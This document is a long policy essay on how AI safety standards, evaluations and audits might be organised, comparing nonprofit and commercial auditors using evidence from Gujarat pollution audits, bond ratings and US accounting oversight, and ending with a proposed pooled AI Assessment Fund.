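# Nonprofit and Commercial Institutions for AI Safety Standards and Accountability

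## The proposed division of labour and the reasons for it

An AI safety standard is a written set of requirements or test methods for judging an AI system or the company behind it. An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do, for instance whether a chatbot can help someone build a pathogen, or whether it deceives its users. In an audit, an outsider with access to non-public information checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. Most of the companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models.

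Few people outside the developers do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with 48 contributors, estimates that probably a few hundred full-time staff specialise in frontier AI safety evaluation, most of them in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Philanthropy and the developers themselves each fund part of the work. If the field is to grow, somebody has to decide what kind of organisation should do it.

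One view is that nonprofits should write the standards, test systems against them, publish the results and hold companies to account when they fall short, while companies should sell products, charge for services and raise investment. *Independence is the work*, a policy page from Fide AI, a small nonprofit that evaluates AI for faith institutions, proposes nearly the same split. It assigns standards, research, public reporting and accountability to nonprofits, and products, equity and investment to companies. Supporters worry that a body that sells to developers, or hopes to, has a reason to write rules its customers can pass and to keep quiet about those that fail. They add that companies have little reason to adopt a standard owned by a competitor.

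Some who want outside scrutiny divide the work differently. Brundage and colleagues would let both nonprofits and companies carry out audits, with a nonprofit above them as an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries and asked which tests a government should run itself. For AI, they recommend that governments be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need inside access, and that a private market under public oversight handle audits of governance and security.

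### Four legal forms

A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint, and because of it a nonprofit has no shareholders. The relevant kinds of American nonprofit here are the charity and the trade association. The relevant kinds of company are the ordinary corporation and the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

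| Form | Where a surplus can go | Whose interests count | Who can enforce this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Back into its work | The public's | State attorneys general; the tax authority, for the exemption |
| Trade association | Back into its work | Those of a whole line of business | The tax authority, for the exemption; members, by withdrawing support |
| PBC | To shareholders | Shareholders', affected people's and the stated public benefit, in balance | Shareholders above a minimum holding |
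| Ordinary company | To shareholders | Shareholders', over the long term | Shareholders |

Both nonprofit forms, charities and trade associations, are subject to the same ban on private gain. The US tax authority, the IRS, sets out the ban for charities on its guidance page *Inurement/private benefit* and for trade associations in *Exemption requirements*. But a charity must not operate for private interests at all, while a trade association exists to improve conditions for its industry and needs meaningful support from its members.

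That difference limits the testing a charity can do. In *Rev. Rul. 68-164* (1968), the IRS accepted that a nonprofit could qualify as a charity by writing advisory safety standards for small boats and publishing its findings. In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), it turned down a nonprofit that mainly tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, which needed the tests before they could sell the drugs. The IRS explained in a later ruling that such testing primarily serves the manufacturers' private interest. A joint nonprofit that manufacturers set up to test and certify their product can instead qualify as a trade association, under a 1970 ruling that the IRS has cited since. These rulings fit AI only loosely, because developers often commission pre-release evaluations that no law requires. Still, the IRS classifies testing by who benefits from it, and it can treat a tester as serving private interests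 even if the tester never distributes any profit.

The two kinds of company differ in their directors' duties. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains the law in Delaware, the leading state for American incorporations, after a court decision of 29 July 2026. Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the greatest long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Directors of a PBC must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. In the case, MPower Financing, a student lender and PBC, ran short of cash and accepted a rescue that allowed two lenders to raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Some stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched properly for a better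 deal. The court dismissed the claim, holding that PBC directors need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of everything else.

Outsiders have little power to make a PBC use that freedom well. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over the balancing, so the intended beneficiaries cannot. The company must report on its public benefit to its stockholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or seek outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

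### Hansmann's argument for nonprofits

The leading economic argument for giving a job to a nonprofit comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, which *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) takes as its starting point. Hansmann argued that profit-seeking firms serve buyers well when buyers can compare offers, agree on clear terms and check afterwards that they got what they paid for. In some trades, buyers can't do this. A nursing-home patient, for example, may be too frail to judge the care or complain about it, and the bill often goes to an insurer with less stake in the quality of the care. The owner can then spend less on care and keep the savings.

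Hansmann used the term "contract failure" for cases where customers cannot inspect the service they are buying, so a provider can cut quality and keep the money it saves. The law forbids the people who control a nonprofit from keeping that money, so they have less motive to cheat, and customers have some reason to prefer a nonprofit. Hansmann accepted that an organisation without a profit motive may run less efficiently, and claimed only that the reassurance can outweigh this in trades like nursing care.

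Hansmann's argument is about sellers who cheat their customers, so it fits AI audits only in part. Readers of an audit cannot repeat the work, since the evidence is confidential, and a careless report may look much like a careful one. But when a developer hires its own auditor, the developer is the customer, and a lenient audit may suit it. The people harmed are readers who paid nothing. The argument fits better where a donor pays for an evaluation on the public's behalf and cannot easily tell whether it was done well. Ira Mark Ellman argued more generally in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) that contract failure helps to explain nonprofits that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve paying customers.

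*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes even the claim that nonprofit managers have a weaker motive to do poor work. It argues that managers who cannot take home a profit can still benefit from poor work because it requires less effort. It also argues that buyers cannot use nonprofit status to identify trustworthy providers, because adopting it costs an untrustworthy, inefficient provider no more than a trustworthy one. This argument is theoretical and assumes that managers want income, leisure or both. Hwang and Lund argue instead that a credible purpose can direct managers, motivate staff and give outsiders a standard to enforce, partly filling the role of shareholders in a company. They cite survival as one sign of success. About 0.9% of American for-profit hospitals close each year, and the rate for nonprofit hospitals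 is 0.7 percentage points lower. However, these closure rates don't show whether a nonprofit would report honestly on a powerful client or donor.

Even if Hansmann was right about the motive, the ban stops only the distribution of profits and doesn't limit salaries. Hwang and Lund note that nonprofit managers can pay themselves handsomely with no shareholders to object, and that state attorneys general, the official monitors, generally lack the resources and incentives to watch closely. Donors may favour particular conclusions, and employees may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Any evaluator also needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or internal data, or to speak to staff. This access dependence would remain even if every evaluator were a nonprofit.

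### The case for companies

Nonprofits cannot sell shares to investors, so they have to fund expansion through donations, loans or fees. A company can sell shares and use the money to hire before the revenue arrives. This matters because the field is small. Brundage and colleagues judge that existing organisations could not immediately meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for audits at the highest levels of assurance.

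Staff are the scarcest resource. People who can test a frontier model can usually also get a job building one, and many experts already hold equity in the developers. A nonprofit can offer a salary, benefits and limited performance pay, while a company can also offer its own shares, which may be the only way to compete for some of these people. A company's owners also monitor the whole operation in a way donors seldom do, because waste and excessive pay reduce their dividends and they can vote out the directors.

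Stein and colleagues also credit private auditors with speed. In their comparison of idealised types, auditors chosen by the auditee form a flexible market, while public bodies adapt slowly and publicly appointed auditors have to go through tendering. They also note that an auditor who wants to be rehired may go easy on the client. Evidence from factory inspection and bond ratings supports this concern. They describe how industries divide the work but did not measure which division catches more problems.

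A large commercial clientele can make an auditor more independent, because a firm with a hundred clients depends little on any one of them. Other professions treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor specialising in frontier developers may find it hard to stay under such a limit, because there are so few of them. A firm that also serves other AI companies would find it easier. Nonprofits can take many clients too, but the drug-testing ruling is an obstacle for a charity that supports itself by testing products for their makers.

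Insurers also have a direct financial interest in accurate audits, because they have to pay the claims if they misjudge a developer's safety. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services", meaning the parties who should hire the auditor. Two of the paper's 48 contributors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in that market. A charity that issues a mistaken clean report loses reputation and perhaps donors, but it has no claims to pay. However, an insurer loses nothing on harms that its policy excludes or on damage above the policy's limit, and some of the harms people fear from frontier AI would far exceed the limit of any policy.

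### Four channels of influence and five questions

Supporters of nonprofit and commercial institutions both worry that someone with a stake in a judgement will distort it. Such influence can come through money, access, people or legal pressure.

Money includes fees, donations and investment, and the prospect of more. Even if a contract rules out payment that depends on the result, an auditor may suspect that a harsh report will lose it next year's work. This suspicion is strongest under an auditee-pays arrangement, in which the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues discuss alternatives, including payment by insurers and pooled funding, where many companies pay into a fund that none of them controls. They recommend no particular model because there is little evidence on the alternatives.

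A developer can pressure an evaluator by controlling access to its models, even if no payment is involved. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get to see the next model, and its staff know this when they draft the report. One partial remedy, familiar from accounting, is adverse inference. If a company withholds material without a good reason, the auditor counts the refusal against it.

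A company can influence auditors who hold its shares, have just left it, or would like to join it. Finance deals with this through disclosure and cooling-off periods, and Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the developer. Applied strictly, such rules could leave too few qualified auditors. Former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares at short notice, and a long cooling-off period would exclude many of the people who know the systems best. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work led by someone else.

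Legal pressure comes mostly from contracts. Evaluations with inside access nearly always run under confidential terms that the two sides negotiate case by case, and those terms can restrict what the evaluator examines and publishes. A researcher with no contract may have to break a product's terms of use to test its defences. This risk has led to calls for safe harbours, which would protect good-faith testers from legal action.

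Five questions make it possible to compare one arrangement with another, whatever the legal form of the organisations in it:

- Who writes the rules?
- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who pays?
- Who grants access?
- Who controls publication?

In the usual private evaluation of an unreleased model, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, the developer decides whether the evaluation happens and whom to invite. The developer also grants the access and, through the contract, has a large say over scope, timing and publication. Either the developer or a philanthropist may fund the evaluation, and the evaluator may design the tests itself.

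## Who chooses and pays the inspector: factories in Gujarat and bond ratings

Most companies that undergo an outside check choose and pay the checker. Financial auditors, food-safety certifiers and AI auditors usually work on these terms. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditors on a four-step scale according to who controls them. For the top grade, someone other than the audited company must appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms are one grade lower because the audited company pays.

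It is hard to measure how much an audit report is distorted when the audited company pays for it, because someone has to find out what an honest report would have contained. Researchers did this for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a second team took the same readings as the auditors. A study of American corporate bonds compared two agencies that rated the same bonds but began charging the issuers four years apart.

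### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a certified private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards on paper limited a team to 15 plants a year and a firm to three consecutive years with the same client, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

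Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit results were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying only about 24,000 (roughly $480). At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

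- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover honest work and a small margin.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

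Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors working under those rules had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% that were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% just within it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance.

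The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just within the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. Differences in quality between firms cannot explain this gap. This is the study's most useful comparison for an argument about legal form, because the firm's owners and legal form were the same at both plants and only the terms of the job differed.

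About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came almost entirely from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference is due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only 2.7 percentage points from 57%, which was not statistically significant.

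This pattern fits how the regulator penalized plants. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. An honest report therefore put mainly the worst polluters at risk of these penalties. If the regulator had ignored the reports, better audits might have made them more accurate without reducing pollution.

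The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each achieved alone. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work in isolation. With a central pool but no random assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. With higher pay but no re-checks, auditors could keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. When it did, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This evidence is weaker than the main result because something else could have changed between the two years.

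Gujarat adopted much of the package. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the experiment, says the state's revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random assignment of auditors, a preset fee and re-checks by academic auditors. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed cost. Plants are therefore paying for their own audits again, but they no longer choose the auditor or set the price.

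India's national rules are less clear about who chooses the auditor. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), require random assignment in one rule, but another lists audits that the project's owner assigns among the auditor's duties. They leave fees to later guidelines. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique from Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in the rules on transparency and on who holds authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

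### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two leading American agencies, originally sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals. They later switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, possibly because photocopiers had made the manuals easy to share.

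*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between those dates as a natural comparison. It covers corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, with Moody's rating of each bond as the benchmark for S&P's. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market would not explain this, since it should have affected both agencies.

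The effect was modest. In a 2011 summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds with higher expected fees, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or with lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

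The higher ratings may have been more accurate, however. An issuer that pays an agency may also show it confidential information, and the agency may learn that the company is sounder than it looks from outside. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) tested this explanation on the same two switches. More optimistic ratings from an agency paid by issuers predicted higher future profits, and such agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. On this reading, the earlier ratings had been too low. The rise was concentrated in high-fee bonds, which looks suspicious but could also be because clients who pay more share more information.

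Later evidence is mixed. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, cite two studies that found investor-paid ratings more accurate than issuer-paid ones. But accounting professor Sam Bonsall and colleagues argue in a later paper, summarised by Penn State's Smeal College of Business, that issuer-paid agencies behave responsibly to protect their reputations.

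Behr and colleagues offer another explanation for lax ratings in the 1970s. In June 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the capital that brokers must hold to ratings from a few recognised agencies, including Moody's and S&P. Issuers then needed a rating from one of these agencies, however good or bad the rating was. They found that companies with a given Moody's rating were more likely to default if Moody's issued the rating after the rule than before it. Moody's had been charging issuers since 1970, so a change in who paid it cannot explain the decline. This doesn't overturn the result for S&P, which came from comparing the two agencies, because the rule covered both.

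The practitioner's objection in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* goes further. Hardly anyone issued new subprime mortgage bonds after June 2007, so S&P could no longer win new business by keeping its ratings of the old ones inflated. But removing a reason to inflate ratings doesn't give an agency a reason to make them accurate, or the skill to do so. In Gujarat, the re-checks and bonuses gave auditors a reason to be accurate, and the work required fairly ordinary laboratory skills.

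The United States has considered a remedy like Gujarat's. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to study whether an outside body could assign agencies to rate structured products, which are securities built from pools of loans. The SEC asked the public whether this was feasible in its *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*. The law firm Orrick reported that the SEC's December 2012 study described assignment and two alternatives, and recommended a roundtable as the next step.

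### The auditor's incentive as a sum

Suppose a client deserves to fail. An honest report may cost the auditor its future contracts with that client, and a false pass may bring a penalty. Let *p* be the chance that honesty loses the contracts and *V* their value, *q* the chance that someone catches a false pass and *F* the penalty. Counting only money, a false pass pays when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *F*.

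In an invented example, an auditor's future contracts are worth $500,000, and an honest failing report has a 60% chance of losing them, so it costs the auditor $300,000 on average. If the auditor instead issues a false pass, there is a 5% chance of getting caught and losing $2 million, for an average cost of $100,000, which is $200,000 less than the honest report.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from honesty | Expected penalty for a false pass | What pays |
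|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, 5% chance of detection | $300,000 | $100,000 | False pass, by $200,000 |
| Random assignment, 5% chance of detection | $0 | $100,000 | Honesty, by $100,000 |
| Client chooses, 20% chance of detection | $300,000 | $400,000 | Honesty, by $100,000 |
| Client chooses a nonprofit, 5% chance of detection | $300,000 | $100,000 | False pass, by $200,000 |

Random assignment removes the first term. If the client has no say in who audits it next year, the auditor cannot lose that work by writing a harsh report, and even a weak penalty is enough to make honesty the better choice. Re-checks act on the second term by raising the chance of detection. In this example, any chance above 15% makes honesty the better choice even when the client hires the auditor.

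The calculation leaves out the cost of doing the audit. An auditor who invents the readings saves the laboratory bill, even if randomly assigned and paid a flat fee. In the second row, an auditor who could save more than $100,000 by skipping the tests would still come out ahead. The old price of an audit in Gujarat was well below the cost of proper sampling, which suggests that auditors were tempted to skip the tests. This is a reason to doubt that random assignment would have been enough without the re-checks.

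A nonprofit that depends on the same client faces the same financial calculation. On Hansmann's argument, the temptation should be weaker because the nonprofit has no owners to receive the $200,000, but its managers still have to pay salaries and want to keep their own jobs. The nonprofit can avoid this pressure if it doesn't need the client's money, for instance because a foundation covers its costs. A company with the same outside funding could avoid it too, but both would then have to worry about the funder's opinion of their reports.

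Neither study tests whether nonprofits are more honest than companies. S&P was a commercial rating agency before and after 1974, and Gujarat's auditors were private firms under both sets of rules. The Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors and how closely their work was checked, while the bond study followed a change in who paid for ratings. Both are evidence that such terms can shift an inspector's judgements even when its legal form stays the same. A nonprofit might still do somewhat better than a company on identical terms, but testing that would require a direct comparison.

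### What carries over to AI

An evaluator hired by a frontier developer has the same incentive, because the developer can decline to hire it again, but Gujarat's remedy would not transfer as easily.

Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked in the experiment's first year, and they all measured the same short list of pollutants in the same way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) listed only six private organisations that evaluate AI models or attack them to find weaknesses. These organisations specialise, and a team that is good at detecting deception may know little about pathogens. A lottery could easily send a team without the right expertise, and excluding those with a tie to the developer would not always be possible.

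Duflo and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty and suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. For AI, that might mean keeping one evaluator through several model releases. They also note that a concentrated market gives auditors a stronger reason to protect their reputations, but that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without oversight. The 1975 rating rule is a further warning that if a law requires developers to buy audits from a short approved list, the auditors on it will have customers whether or not their work is good.

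Paying from a central pool is simple by comparison, and proposals for pooled funding in AI borrow the idea, but the fee is harder to set for AI. The researchers in Gujarat could work out the cost of an audit from the regulator's sampling charges. An evaluation of a frontier model has no natural end, because another week of testing may turn up something new. A flat fee therefore rewards evaluators for stopping early, unless someone can tell that they did.

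Re-checking is the hardest part to transfer to AI. A college technician in Gujarat could return to the same chimney ten days later, measure the same pollutant with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If the auditor's readings repeatedly differed widely from the technician's, the auditor was probably at fault. Two honest AI evaluators can disagree much more. One may find a dangerous ability because it wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools, while the other misses it through less skill or less time. Few AI tests have an agreed pass mark, either. The chance of catching a false pass is therefore low, and a heavy penalty is hard to justify when the result may have been an honest miss.

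Bond ratings can also be re-checked, though more slowly, by seeing which borrowers default over the years. Some AI risks may leave a similar record, such as how often people get past a model's safeguards after release. For the worst risks, collecting such a record would mean waiting for the harm to happen.

To re-check an AI evaluation, a competent second team also needs computing power, test data and access to the model, and developers or a few well-resourced institutions control most of these. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence, separate from the freedom to publish. It examines twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa and finds that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 joint exercise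 on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran the models itself.

Some weaker measures don't require random assignment or a second laboratory. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a client pays its auditor directly, publishing the terms of the audit may improve its quality. They also want limits on the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits. Those limits would matter even under random assignment, because an auditor the company can't drop may still hope to sell it consulting work.

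Even with random assignment or a central pool, a developer would still control access to its models. In Gujarat, a plant had to use the auditor it was assigned, and one that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants under the new rules filed no report in each year of the experiment. An AI law that takes the choice of auditor away from developers would also have to set consequences for developers that deny the auditor access.

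## A compulsory fee on industry: accounting oversight and proposals for AI

The United States has financed the oversight of company accounts through a compulsory fee since 2003. Listed companies above a minimum size pay the fee each year, and the money supports two private nonprofits. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules that companies follow when they report their profits and debts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for the firms that audit those reports, inspects their work and disciplines them. Each company still chooses its own audit firm and pays it separately.

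### From Enron to a statutory fee

Before 2002, audit firms reviewed one another's work, and FASB relied partly on donations from companies and accounting firms. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, proposed barring audit firms from selling consulting to the companies they audited. According to Cray's *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?*, the plan failed because members of Congress threatened to withdraw the SEC's funding.

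That year Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, earned about $50 million from the energy company Enron, half of it from consulting, according to FindLaw. A quarrel over the accounts could therefore have cost Andersen twice what it earned from the audit, though the fees do not prove that it was lenient with Enron. In October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in early December. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 on charges connected with its Enron work, and the firm gave up its licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes that the damage to its reputation kept the firm from recovering.

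Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act created the PCAOB and stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. In April 2003 the SEC recognised FASB, which had existed since 1973, as the standard-setter that the new fee would support.

### How the fee works

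Each body draws up a budget, and the U.S. Code divides the amount due from listed companies according to their market value over the previous year:

company's payment = total fee × (company's market value ÷ market value of all paying companies).

In 2026 a company that made up 1% of the total would pay about $2.8 million towards the PCAOB and $290,000 towards FASB.

According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing, and neither do investment funds worth $500 million or less. Larger funds pay based on a tenth of their value. The PCAOB collects both fees and charges 6% interest on late payments. With a few exceptions, an auditor may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while either fee is overdue. Listed companies need an audit opinion for their annual filings, so refusing to pay would soon cause them much more trouble than paying.

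| | FASB | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Writes accounting rules | Writes audit rules; inspects and disciplines audit firms |
| Budget, 2026 | $55.3 million | $362.1 million |
| Fee, 2026 | About $29 million | $306.0 million |
| Who pays the fee | Listed companies | Listed companies ($280.3 million) and broker-dealers ($25.7 million) |
| SEC's power over the money | Reviews the fee | Approves the budget and the fee |

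In 2024, 8,706 companies paid FASB a total of $42.9 million, an average of about $4,900, according to CFO Dive. Because so many companies pay and none can refuse, a single angry company has little financial leverage over FASB or the PCAOB. The PCAOB also has no financial reason to punish auditors, because the law sends its fines to a scholarship programme for accounting students.

The SEC has much more power over the PCAOB's money than any company does. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes ten months of exchanges over the 2026 budget. The PCAOB sent an outline of its plans in March 2025, received guidance and submitted a preliminary budget. The SEC replied with a "passback" letter in November, the PCAOB adopted its final version in December, and the SEC approved it in January. Although the fees are not public money by law, the White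 House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, which must hold back $20.6 million in 2026.

The PCAOB has since adopted a smaller budget for 2027. Umesh (2026) reported in November, in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, that the budget still needed the SEC's approval.

### Lobbying, leaks and budget cuts

Companies that cannot withhold money from FASB can still lobby Congress. In 1994, before the fee existed, the Senate voted 88–9 for a resolution against FASB's plan to make companies count stock options as an expense, and FASB dropped the plan. FASB tried again after Enron. In 2004 the House voted 312–111 for a bill to weaken the new rule, but the Senate never passed it and the rule took effect. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman that Congress would act unless FASB relaxed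 the rules on valuing assets that banks could not easily sell. FASB eased them three weeks later. Secure funding may have helped FASB in 2004, but it did not protect FASB from Congress, which could overrule it.

Audit firms could also influence the PCAOB's staff by offering them jobs. In 2013 the PCAOB found deficiencies in nearly half of the audits it inspected at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms. KPMG then recruited a PCAOB supervisor. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that he downloaded confidential inspection material before leaving. A PCAOB inspector allegedly gave him more and later joined KPMG, and a third employee leaked inspection plans while looking for a job there. KPMG partners allegedly used the leaked information to review and revise the paperwork for their audits of at least seven banks before the inspectors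 arrived.

KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's order against it and paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The criminal cases against individuals failed because they relied mainly on wire fraud, which requires taking property. After a 2022 appeal ruling in another case, prosecutors conceded that they could not show the inspection plans were property, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). A court threw out the former inspector's convictions in 2024, after she had served eight months in prison, Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports. A body that planned surprise tests of AI models would therefore need its own confidentiality rules and limits on job moves, because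 general fraud law might not cover a leak.

Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. In May the House voted 215–214 for a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC and ended its fee (Ho, *Former Regulators, Academics Say Provision to Eliminate PCAOB Violates Byrd Rule*, 2025). A Senate draft would also have stopped the SEC from using its transaction fees to pay for the extra work (Bloomberg Tax, *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees*, 2025). In June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that abolishing the PCAOB was a policy change that did not belong in a budget bill. The plan would then have needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and senators dropped it (Journal of Accountancy, *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*).

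The PCAOB survived, but its budget and staff have shrunk. Its 2026 budget was 9.4% lower than the previous year's, and the fee was 18.4% lower (Ho, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026). The PCAOB expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 over the year. CFO Dive reported that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins defended closer control of the budget by arguing that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies (quoted in King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026).

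The SEC also appointed three new PCAOB members and a new chair, who had spent his career at EY, one of the firms the PCAOB inspects. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that new administrations often replace the board. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert assess their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by August the PCAOB was also preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

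Some of these cuts may be sensible savings, and Atkins maintains that the PCAOB's mission "remains crucial". But Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that while the SEC thinks FASB can do more with less, it wants the PCAOB to "do less with less". The cuts could reduce the number of inspections and make it harder for the PCAOB to match private salaries. Lower relative pay would make jobs at audit firms more tempting to its staff, which was part of the problem in the KPMG case.

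Audit firms sometimes oppose lighter regulation because compulsory work earns them fees. Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that in September 2026 firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that they could lose if the SEC eased some post-Enron rules. Evaluators paid under a future AI law would have a similar reason to defend tests that were no longer useful.

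### An AI Assessment Fund, or "pay but not select"

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The accounting fee pays only for rules and oversight, whereas this fund would choose and pay the assessors, much as the central pool paid the auditors in Gujarat. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade association of developers, would recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. The paper also proposes that assessors rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

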